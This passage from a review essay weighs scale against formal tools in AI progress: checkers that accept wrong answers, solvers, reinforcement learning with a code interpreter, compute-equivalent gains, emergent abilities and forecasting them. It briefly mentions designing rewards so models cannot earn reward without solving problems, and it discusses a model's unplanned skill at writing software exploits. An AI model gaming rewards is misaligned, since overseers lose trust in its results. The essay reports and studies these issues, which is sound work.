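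The share of wrong answers among those accepted rose with the number of attempts allowed. The formula doesn't predict this rise because it describes a single problem, and Stroebl and colleagues had a mixture. For example, a test might contain 50 easy problems, where one attempt in two is right, and 50 hard ones, where one in 1,000 is. If the checker passes 1% of wrong answers and the model gets up to five attempts at each problem, about 6% of accepted answers are wrong, nearly all of them on the hard problems. With up to 200 attempts, 43% are wrong, because the extra attempts add about five right answers and 38 wrong ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts rechecked answers that an automatic checker had accepted and found more false acceptances on problems where the model had needed more attempts.

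Stroebl and colleagues also found that when a wrong answer did four times as much harm as a right answer did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even with free computation. Weaker models wrote more of the solutions that passed the ordinary tests but failed the thorough ones. In many cases a weak model with unlimited attempts couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, which is evidence for scale.

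None of this applies to a checker that never accepts a wrong answer. Stroebl and colleagues put proof checkers in that category, but say that most subjects have no such checker. Much of the effect also comes from tasks with limited tests. So the case for generate and check is strong in formal mathematics and much less certain where the checker is a few software tests.

### Letting a solver find the answer

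A model can also translate a problem into formal language for a solver, as in the hospital rota described earlier. The solver then finds the answer, so the model doesn't have to guess it. Belle and Marcus call this a good remedy for invented answers to puzzles and mathematical questions.

In a small puzzle, Ada, Ben and Cal each give one talk, one at a time. Ada speaks immediately after Cal. Cal speaks first only if Ada speaks last. In what order do they speak?

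The model writes A, B and C for the positions of Ada, Ben and Cal, and states that they are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. It translates the clue about Ada following Cal as A = C + 1, which leaves two possible orders, Cal, Ada, Ben and Ben, Cal, Ada. It translates the "only if" clue as "if C = 1, then A = 3". The solver rejects Cal, Ada, Ben because Cal is first and Ada isn't last, and returns Ben, Cal, Ada. We could solve this in our heads for three speakers, but twenty speakers can appear in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders. A solver can handle that many by ruling out large groups of them at once.

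The words "only if" are easy to mistranslate, and the consequences depend on the mistake.

| How the model translates the "only if" clue | What the solver finds |
|---|---|
| If Cal is first, Ada is last (correct) | Ben, Cal, Ada |
| If Ada is last, Cal is first | Cal, Ada, Ben |
| Cal is first exactly when Ada is last | No possible order |
| Leaves it out | Both orders |

A harness can catch the last two mistakes if it makes the solver search for more than one answer, since a puzzle should have exactly one. It cannot catch the reversed clue, because the solver returns a single order that satisfies every constraint the model wrote. Running the solver again or checking its answer against the same constraints gives the same wrong result.

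Scientific American describes an early test in which Marcus and Doug Lenat, the founder of a long-running project to write common sense as logical rules, asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The output looked right at first, but one statement said that the date was touching the object. GPT-3 is now a very old model, and translation has probably improved a great deal with scale and training. If so, solvers have become more useful because the models that translate for them have improved.

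Kambhampati and colleagues object to using models only to translate problems for a solver. A solver accepts only problems that can be expressed in its language, and it may take too long on a large one. They prefer separate checkers, which are easier to combine. For example, one can check a trip's budget and another its timetable. They concede that where a solver does fit the problem, it can be orders of magnitude more efficient than asking a model to guess repeatedly. But generating and checking plans also requires a correct statement of the problem. A checker that lacks the budget limit will accept a plan that exceeds it.

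### Does calling Python count?

Much of Marcus's evidence in 2025 was that models score higher when they can run Python, including results from the launch of xAI's Grok 4. A commenter in *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, an online discussion of his essay, said the essay looked like a surrender. The commenter argued that if giving a model an interpreter is a victory for Marcus, the big AI companies have been winning since 2022. The complaint is that "neurosymbolic" used to mean a rival to the companies' approach and now includes that approach.

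Marcus answers by quoting Chollet, who says a language model with a code interpreter is "obviously" neurosymbolic, because the interpreter is an enormously complex symbolic system. Marcus adds that he never wanted to abandon deep learning. In 2018 he called it one tool among many, while Hinton was mocking hybrids. In a later post on X, Marcus says he doesn't see the laboratories' use of harnesses and neurosymbolic tools as a failure. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that he changed sides.

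It doesn't settle what the word means. Chollet calls his definitions "universally accepted", but Kambhampati and colleagues say the word doesn't apply even to a model that translates for a solver. Belle and Marcus leave open, in a footnote, whether an interpreter counts in the same way as a solver. The two differ because a solver has its own search method, while an interpreter runs whatever method the model wrote. The difference is smaller when the model writes a search program in Python.

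Both sides also claim the same successes. Sutton counts the victory of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a win for search and learning. Chollet calls AlphaGo neurosymbolic and says that human programmers designed most of its intelligence, including its search procedure. They agree about how the program worked, so its victory isn't evidence for one view over the other.

The weak claim for formal tools is that a language model achieves more when it can call exact programs. The strong claim is that the reasoning process itself needs symbols, so variables, structured representations and records of individuals must be built into whatever decides the next step. A model that calls Python supports only the weak claim, because the network still makes the decisions. Marcus accepts this. He says that AI needs far more integration than a "mere bolt-on", and that keeping language models at the core may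 be a mistake.

Evidence for the strong claim is thinner and comes from narrow tasks. Scientific American describes AI researcher Jiayuan Mao's work on questions such as whether a rubber object is behind a green one. A neural network alone needed 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy. Mao used a network only to recognise the objects and a symbolic program to reason about them, and reached 92% with 1% of the examples. That is a large reduction in training data, but "behind" and "green" are easy to write as rules, and most tasks people give language models are not. A better test would compare a general system that has symbols built in with a language model that has the same tools and a similar amount of training computation.

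The strong claim could also become impossible to refute. Marcus says that recent reasoning models borrow from symbolic AI when they search and try several solutions. On that view, a model that succeeds without calling a tool still counts as evidence for his position, much as any new use of computation counts as evidence for scale.

Chollet's research is moving away from language models altogether. According to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns like humans*, he co-founded the laboratory Ndea to combine deep learning with program synthesis. By April 2026 Ndea was describing its work as "an alternative to Deep Learning itself". In *Deep Learning with Python*, he expects interest in network-guided program search to grow over the next 10 to 20 years and expects program synthesis to take off over the next few decades. So even his forecasts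 give little reason to expect much from the strong claim between 2027 and 2029.

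## The view that tool use is itself learned through training

People who think scale and tools can't be separated argue that a tool helps a model only to the extent that the model has learned to use it. If so, the gains from scale and tools multiply each other, and a better model gets more out of the same code interpreter.

Developers already train models to use tools. OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* says the company trained both models to use tools within their chain of thought, which improved their reasoning about when and how to call a tool. The 2025 launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, adds that the company used reinforcement learning for this training.

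### Reinforcement learning with an interpreter

OpenAI hasn't published its procedure in detail, but researchers at ByteDance have published theirs in *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They took written solutions to mathematics problems, replaced the hand calculations with code and its output, and threw away any solution whose final answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further, on the small set of solutions that remained, to teach it roughly what a solution with code looks like.

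Reinforcement learning came next. Each attempt at a problem goes as follows:

1. The model reads the problem and writes some reasoning in ordinary text.
2. Where a calculation would help, it writes code, followed by a marker that closes the code.
3. The harness pauses the model, runs the code in a sealed-off environment, and adds the output or error message to the model's input.
4. The model carries on from there, perhaps writing more code, until it gives a final answer.
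5. A program compares the answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and −1 if they don't.
6. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the model's own text and code more likely if the attempt did well, and less likely if it did badly.

The reward does not depend on whether the code ran. Feng and colleagues kept it this simple to give the model fewer ways to earn reward without solving the problem.

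The training algorithm also skips the interpreter's output, a step known as masking. The rule in *What Broke & Why* (2026) is to train on the tokens the model chose, which are its reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and to mask whatever came from outside. The model still reads the output, but training doesn't teach it to produce that output. *Tool-Star* (2025) reports that when a small model trained with several tools and no mask, the reward quickly collapsed to −1, in contrast to earlier findings with a single tool.

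The procedure depends on how good the model already is. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose two attempts out of eight are right, and a right attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each right attempt scores 1.73 standard deviations above average and each wrong one 0.58 below. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every attempt is average and the model learns nothing from the problem. *AgentMath* (2025) describes a system that drops such problems from training.

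If each attempt has a 25% chance of success, a model will get both right and wrong answers on about 90% of problems in eight attempts, compared with fewer than 8% of problems if the chance is 1%. A weak model therefore learns from far fewer problems, even with the same interpreter and the same number of attempts. Developers can give it easier problems, but then it learns to use the tool only on those.

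### What the network learns and what stays in the tool

Feng and colleagues tested their model on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition. With the interpreter, the model scored 40.9% after fine-tuning alone and 67.0% after 400 steps of reinforcement learning. The interpreter did not change, so the extra 26 points came from learning. By the end, the model used code on nearly 98% of questions, started writing it earlier in its answers, and wrote programs about five times as long. Its answers shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000 because code had replaced long calculations.

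One problem is to find the greatest four-digit number that becomes a multiple of 7 whenever any one of its digits is changed to 1. Before reinforcement learning, the model worked through the remainders in text and got 5,624, which has the property but is not the greatest such number. Afterwards, the model wrote a short program that tried the digits in turn, with the first digit counting down from 9, and found the correct answer, 5,694. The model had learned to turn the problem into a search that Python could run. Without Python, it might still set up the search correctly, but it would have to carry it out in text.

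Payoungkhamdee and colleagues studied what distinguishes models that reason well with an interpreter. All the models split problems into parts, but the stronger ones more often checked intermediate results, revised failed attempts and worked backwards from the goal. Adding examples of such habits to the training data improved two of three models but made the third worse, so the habits probably help, but not reliably.

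Some of this skill may come from pretraining. In one case, the model rewrote its program after the interpreter reported that a function called "greedy" was undefined. Feng and colleagues call this self-correction emergent because their training data had no explicit examples of it. But the public text and code used in pretraining probably contain many examples of people fixing that exact error, so reinforcement learning may only have brought out something the model could already do.

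### Compute-equivalent gain

Comparing a tool with a larger training run requires a common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) used the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training computation would have to grow to match the benefit of a technique. The paper reviewed five kinds of technique: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning.

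To calculate the gain, we measure the score of a model trained with computation C, add the technique, and measure again. We then estimate C′, the computation a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score. The gain is C′/C.

Toolformer, for example, was a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. Training it took about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, compared with about 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3. It still beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold. Fine-tuning it to use the tools took only about 0.1% as much computation as pretraining.

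| Technique | Test | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Facts, mathematics, dates | Over 20 |
| Toolformer | Question answering | Over 7 |
| Toolformer | Translation | 1 (no gain) |
| WebGPT, a GPT-3 model with a web browser | Long answers to questions | About 13 |
| WebGPT, picking the best of several answers | TruthfulQA, on popular misconceptions | Over 220 |
| Retrieving similar text from a database | Predicting Wikipedia text | About 43 |
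| Retrieving similar text from a database | LAMBADA, another prediction test | Almost none |

The figure of 13 for WebGPT measures the value of learning to use the browser better, not the difference between a model with a browser and a model without one. Davidson and colleagues derived it from the finding that eight times as many human demonstrations of browsing helped more than increasing the model's size from 13 billion parameters to 175 billion.

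The gain varies with the task, partly because a calculator only helps with calculation and partly because scale helps more on some tests than on others. If larger models hardly improve on a test, any technique that works will appear equivalent to an enormous amount of computation. That may have inflated the figure of 220, since a larger model may repeat popular misconceptions more fluently. If a model can't do the task at all without the tool, such as running a chemistry experiment, the gain can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of computation.

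The gain from tool use also varies with model size. Small versions of Toolformer had difficulty learning to use their tools. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of computation, f(C), so any single figure for the gain applies at only one scale.

The comparisons were also rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and Toolformer and GPT-3 came from different model families. GPT-3 had trained on too little text for its size. The refitted loss formula given earlier implies that a better-proportioned model could have matched it with about 60% of the computation, which would lower the threshold of 20 to about 12. The table is good evidence that tools could help a lot on the right task in 2023, but its exact figures are uncertain.

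Newer estimates measure different things. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* puts the gain from reasoning models at about 10 on some science and mathematics tests, but that gain comes from longer reasoning, not from tools. In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared models that had each run in more than one harness. In the strongest cases, switching harness gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. This is money saved when the model is used, so it isn't comparable with the figures from 2023. Their usual baseline could already run code, so they weren't measuring the value of having an interpreter. By contrast, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that these two specialised coding harnesses probably didn't let models complete longer tasks than METR's own did.

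### Gains outside the model

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines "non-model gains" as improvements that don't depend on advances in the base model, and divides them into three types. Inference gain comes from using more computation when the model is used. Systems gain comes from tools, harnesses and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Asset gain comes from resources the developer doesn't have, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

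The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* describes an inference gain, in which raising the limit on an agent's computation changed which tasks it could solve. Goemans and colleagues cite Big Sleep as an example of a systems gain. This Google system gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and found a previously unknown software vulnerability. They give no measured example of an asset gain because the assets are secret.

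The categories help regulators see what could change after a model's release, but they are less useful for dividing up credit for capability gains. Goemans and colleagues say that better base models may be a "force multiplier" for systems gains, and that reinforcement learning made models better at using extra inference computation. Gains from systems and from inference computation therefore both depend on the model. They also acknowledge the objection that the base model still limits what a harness can achieve, and that many of the best demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They reply that cheaper models are improving too, so more people can reach a dangerous level of ability even if frontier models still set the maximum.

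Training a model inside its own harness makes it even harder to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could train Claude within Claude Code, its coding harness, and adjust each to suit the other. They can't show from their data that this explains Claude Code's strong results. If it does, part of the gain comes from the match between the two and would disappear if either were replaced with a rival's.

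### Better algorithms and data

Developers keep finding algorithms and data that give the same ability for less training computation, a third source of progress that neither camp says much about. In a newsletter for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho collected estimates of how quickly this happens. They ranged from 1.1 to 300 times less computation each year. He guesses 10 times, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

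Over three years, a tenfold annual rate compounds to 1,000-fold, a twofold rate to 8-fold, and a fiftyfold rate to 125,000-fold. The forecast mentioned earlier, that the computation behind the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, falls well inside that range, so nobody can say with much confidence whether more computation or better software will contribute more. The estimates also mostly leave out post-training, the stage at which models learn to use tools, because companies publish little about how much computation they spend on it.

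Ho thinks that much of the progress comes from better data, including the practice environments that companies buy for reinforcement learning. Another part may come from old inventions that help more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. According to MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, most of the other inventions tested gave small benefits that did not change with scale and together totaled less than tenfold. Some apparent progress in algorithms may therefore result from scaling. But this conclusion extrapolates to 10^23 operations from experiments that used at most about 10^18.

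Tools can also improve training data. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small model trained on a larger model's solutions to programming puzzles. Training on the unfiltered solutions raised its score from 7.5% to 21.5%, while training only on solutions that a Python interpreter had confirmed to work raised it to 38.2%. The interpreter's contribution is in the model's parameters, so switching tools off in the finished system wouldn't reveal it.

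### Can the credit be divided?

Suppose a test gives these scores:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10 | 20 |
| Large model | 30 | 60 |

The best system scores 50 points higher than the worst. If we add the tool first, it adds 10 points and the larger model adds the other 40. If we start with the larger model, it adds 20 and the tool adds 30. The tool's share of the gain is therefore 20% or 60%, depending only on the order. We could average the two and say 40%, but nothing about the systems makes that the right answer.

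Studies that remove one part at a time have a related problem. Removing the tool from the best system lowers its score by 30 points, and replacing its model with the small one lowers it by 40. These losses add up to 70 points, but the total gain was only 50, so supporters of tools and supporters of scale can each cite a correct figure to claim more than half of the gain.

Credit can still be divided when gains multiply, though. In this table, the tool doubles either model's score, and the larger model triples the score with or without the tool. Dividing the credit becomes difficult when these factors change. If the small model scored only 12 with the tool, the tool would multiply its score by 1.2 but the large model's by 2, so no single number would describe how much the tool helps. People who say that models have to learn to use tools should expect this pattern.

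The AIME results from Feng and colleagues fit it:

| | Without the interpreter | With the interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Without reinforcement learning | 26.7% | 40.9% |
| With reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 67.0% |

The interpreter multiplies the score by 1.53 without reinforcement learning and by 1.68 with it. It accounts for 35% of the total gain if it is added before reinforcement learning and 67% if it is added after. These results come from one model on one year's competition, and the table compares training methods, not model sizes. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the model that scored 26.7% had no fine-tuning while the other three did. If fine-tuning on ordinary text solutions would have raised that score, the interpreter's factor without reinforcement learning was below 1.53, and the interaction is stronger than it appears.

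Evidence on whether better models gain more is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that base models with more pretraining computation sometimes scored lower than those with less, whereas the best scores after post-training rose consistently with computation. This suggests that post-training makes better use of large models, though the result doesn't isolate the effect of tools. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness. On the harder tasks, the strongest Anthropic model instead gained the most from a more structured harness, up to 28 percentage points, but models from other companies didn't show this pattern.

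Goemans and colleagues offer a plausible way to reconcile such results. They expect simple aids to matter less as models improve, and complex systems with many tools to matter more. For example, a calculator adds little once a model can multiply, but a model has to be able to follow a program before a debugger is much use to it.

If a system's performance is the product of the two factors, improving either by 10% raises performance by 10%. Someone deciding where to spend money next should therefore buy whichever improvement is cheaper, and doesn't need to work out how much each factor contributed to past gains.

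## Do abilities appear suddenly with scale, and can they be foreseen?

Supporters of scale often say that larger models gain abilities that smaller ones show no sign of. If so, the next training run could produce a valuable or dangerous ability that nobody had planned for. If abilities instead build up gradually, forecasters could predict them from early measurements. Much of the dispute turned out to be about how researchers score tests.

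### Jumps in the early models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Wei and colleagues add that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a graph, the score stays near chance as training computation grows, then rises well above it. CSET points out that the short definition doesn't mention suddenness, although Wei and colleagues clearly exclude abilities that improve gradually.

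Arithmetic is the best-known example. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) gives GPT-3's scores for adding three-digit numbers. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. Another example is MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the one with 280 billion scored 60%. But the Gopher family had no model between 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, so these results can't show whether the score jumped or rose steadily in between.

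One example is encouraging for supporters of scale. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause and suggested a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that redesign.

The size at which an ability appears can also fall. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, perhaps because of better training data. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions at first helped only those with about 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. So even in 2022, the size an ability seemed to need depended on the methods used. Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 tasks by whether performance had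 jumped, and found no clear pattern in the kinds of task where it had.

### Changing how answers are marked

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the sudden jumps in ability come mainly from two ways of scoring that give no credit for getting closer to the right answer. Exact string match gives a point only if the whole answer is right, and multiple-choice grade only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option.

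In "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023), Schaeffer and colleagues gave two arithmetic tasks to four versions of GPT-3, the largest with 175 billion parameters. Performance jumped with size when they scored answers by exact string match, which gives no credit for a partly correct answer. It improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. With many more test problems, they found that even the small models beat chance under exact string match. The earlier tests had too few problems to distinguish a very low score from zero.

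Schaeffer and colleagues checked published claims using BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities identified there appeared under one of those two scores. That share is partly due to how widely BIG-Bench uses them, but the benchmark often scores the same task in several ways, and only 4 of its 39 preferred measures showed any emergent abilities. When they rescored Google's LaMDA family of models, replacing the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the right answer, the jumps disappeared. They also produced jumps on purpose by scoring image networks in a similarly harsh way.

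Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact string match could hide gradual progress. On six tasks, they found that small models' loss on the right answers fell as the models grew, while their scores stayed flat. They couldn't use the falling loss to predict where the scores would start to rise.

### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and fails if any step is wrong. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is the product of the chances of getting each step right, as in the long multiplication example.

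| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all 50 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 61% |

When each step is marked separately, the model improves by a tenth, but the same improvement takes it from finishing almost no tasks to finishing more than half. On a test of 100 such tasks, the model with 90% accuracy per step would score zero about 60% of the time and so appear to lack the ability altogether.

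Real steps aren't independent, and a model may notice a mistake and go back. Suppose a checker caught every wrong step and the model got one more try, with the same 90% chance of getting it right. Accuracy per step would rise to 99%, and success on the whole task would rise from 0.5% to 61%, with no change to the model. A sudden improvement on long tasks is therefore weak evidence that scale was responsible.

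Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, accepts the arithmetic but doesn't think it makes emergence an illusion. In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, he compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks need a long series of correct steps, and we may not know how to break a task into measurable steps until something has solved it. Even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, we may therefore be unable to predict which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the computation could not.

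Barak's conclusion is the right one for forecasting. CSET points out that a model that can almost do a task is seldom much more useful than one that can't do it at all, so the all-or-nothing score is often what matters. It also notes that researchers devised the smooth measures only after seeing the jumps.

### Jumps that remain

Some sudden gains remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots exam results against pretraining loss instead of model size. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, results stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, then improved. The same threshold appeared whether the researchers used accuracy, the probability of the right option or the Brier score.

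The fifty-step explanation suits arithmetic, where a model can get some digits of an answer right. An MMLU answer is a single letter, which leaves less room for partial credit. Averaging may explain part of the effect, since MMLU combines 57 subjects. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reports that mixing easy and hard questions can also create an apparent threshold. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, cites several studies that found sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples, and inside networks during training. It concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases but not all.

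### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Developers can predict loss fairly well, so one approach is to predict the next model's loss and read its likely score off a curve relating loss to score. This requires models that have already passed the threshold, and average loss is a rough guide. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested the usual S-shaped curve on 66 tasks. Even with the true future loss, the curve's predictions were off by 3.56 percentage points on average. On MMLU, it did hardly better than always guessing the average score.

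Hu and colleagues then trained a small neural network on the records of 144 training runs. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted later scores with an average error of 1.99 points. The researchers argue that average loss discards useful information, because two models with the same average may differ in which tokens they predict well. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, and forecasting the rest of a run is easier than forecasting the scores of a much larger model.

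Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast when models would beat chance using only models that didn't. They relied on the fact that fine-tuning on examples of a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples make it appear in weaker models still. They treated the score as flat until the loss falls to some value E, after which it rises in a straight line, and fitted this formula:

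E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt predicts the threshold for a model without fine-tuning. On four tests, the predictions fell within 0.1 of the true threshold, in the same units as the loss formula given earlier, and many were much closer. In some cases the method worked with models trained with only a quarter of the computation needed to reach the threshold.

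An error of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large error in computation. In the earlier example, ten times the computation lowered Chinchilla's loss by only 0.053, although loss falls faster in models as small as those Snell and colleagues used. A fourfold lead in computation also gives little warning if the largest training runs grow as fast as forecasters expect.

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (November 2026) forecast abilities further ahead by giving small models hints of varying strength. A hint could be the opening of a worked solution, the whole solution with some words hidden, or a stronger model's influence on each token the model chose. Without hints, one family of models scored close to zero on school mathematics problems until training reached about 10^22 operations. With half the words of the solution visible, even models trained with about a thousandth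 of that computation scored above 7%. Scores rose smoothly with both hints and scale, so the researchers could fit one curve to both and use it to predict scores without hints.

The curve, fitted to models trained with at most 10^20 operations, predicted the score of a model trained with 10^23 to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and harder tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case the standard curve predicted a score near 100% for a model that scored 12%.

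These results are impressive, but van Adrichem and colleagues already had the large models' scores to check against. Only one of their five model families was designed for studying scale, and for that family they needed repeated training runs at most of its sizes. With the original runs alone, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Their main results also leave out cases where every model scored zero, so they provide little evidence of how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

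Coding agents are harder to forecast because a base model, one that has finished pretraining but not post-training, usually can't operate the harness at all. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, worked around this with recordings of stronger agents solving software problems. They replayed each recording and ran the tests after every change to the code, to find the first edit that made the tests pass. They then put a base model in the position just before that edit and measured three things:

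- how much probability it gave to the successful edit
- whether it could pick that edit out from others that had failed the tests
- whether any of 16 edits it wrote itself passed

For ten base models, the results had rank correlations of 0.964, 0.903 and 0.988 with how well the finished versions did as coding agents, where 1 means identical order. With ten models, 0.988 means the two rankings differ only by one swap between neighbours. HumanEval, a common test of short programming tasks, had a correlation of −0.394, so choosing among these models by their HumanEval scores would tend to favour the worse coding agents.

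This suggests that much of the difference between good and poor coding agents is already present before post-training. It doesn't show that scale caused the difference, since the ten models also differed in data and design. The method ranks models but doesn't predict how many problems each will solve.

Hints require a worked solution, and the coding method requires a recording of a successful attempt. Both can help a laboratory predict when its own model will manage a task that people or stronger models can already do. They help much less with a task that nobody has solved, and not at all with an ability that nobody has thought to test.

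### An objection from complexity science

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object to using the word "emergence" for sudden jumps in ability. In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when a simpler description of the whole predicts its behaviour without tracking the parts. Fluid dynamics, their example, predicts how water flows from a few bulk quantities without following each molecule, and nothing has to happen suddenly. A jump in a test score is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They wouldn't use the word for a program that improves abruptly because it works only once its last piece is in place.

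They think the term "emergence" is especially doubtful for language models, because training adjusts every parameter to fit a huge amount of human knowledge. To show emergence, researchers would have to look inside the network and find a compact internal model that explains the new ability. A possible example is a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which appeared to form an internal picture of the board, though other researchers found something closer to a large collection of separate rules of thumb. CSET interprets the same definition in nearly the opposite way and calls every ability of a neural network emergent, because nobody designs those abilities directly.

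Changing the word wouldn't change forecasts of when a score will rise, but the distinction is relevant to Marcus's doubt about whether a network has learned a rule or only fitted its examples. We can't tell which from a test score alone, however suddenly it rose.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

The results of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, resemble the old graphs. The model is general-purpose but unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for the model, reports that it succeeded 84% of the time on a test of exploiting the Firefox browser, against 15.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, another security test, the score rose only from 0.67 to 0.83.

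Some of the difference may arise because a long task fails if any step fails. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into building blocks and combine them into complete attacks. If a complete attack had ten equally difficult and independent steps, the success rate on each would have to rise only from 83% to 98% to produce the Firefox result. Scores for the separate steps would show whether this happened.

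Outside evidence also suggests a large advance. The UK AI Security Institute calls Mythos Preview a step up at a time when cyber performance was already improving rapidly. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), it solved 73% of the institute's expert-level exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. Its lead over rivals depends on the test. Epoch AI mentions the argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches it on a range of cyber benchmarks, but *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* cites one where Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7.

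That paper also reports Anthropic's explanation that the company didn't train the model for this purpose and that the ability came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article, goes further and says that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks. These claims differ because a developer could truthfully say that it never aimed at exploits even if it had trained a model heavily on finding bugs, reading low-level code and using a debugger, which are much of what writing an exploit involves.

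Outsiders can't check how much of this the training included. *Claude Mythos Preview*, another page of the system-card summary, describes a proprietary mix of internet text, other public and private data, and synthetic data, followed by substantial post-training. If Anthropic's account is accurate, general training can produce a dangerous skill that the developer wasn't aiming for, which is a good reason to test for such skills. But we still don't know whether the improvement came from a larger pretraining run, reinforcement learning with interpreters and tests, or something else. Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 doesn't settle this, since the two models may differ in all of these. Anthropic could narrow this down without releasing its data by publishing scores for smaller models trained in the same way.

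## What a formal tool adds that a larger model lacks

If a larger model could do everything a smaller model does with tools, the choice between them would depend only on cost. Researchers have looked for things a model can't do alone, using a mathematical theorem and experiments that test the same model with and without a tool.

### A theorem about interpreters

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) compare a language model that can only write text with the same model given a tool such as a Python interpreter. They call one full attempt at a problem a trajectory, which includes the reasoning, any code and any tool output. A model's support is the set of trajectories it has a nonzero probability of producing. Because language models give almost every string of tokens a nonzero probability, Lin and Xu also define the empirical support, which includes only trajectories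 whose probability reaches some small threshold.

The theorem states that, for some threshold and some family of problems, the empirical support of the model with the tool includes all of the text-only model's and more. The first step of the proof is that a model with a tool doesn't have to use it, so it can still write anything the text-only model could.

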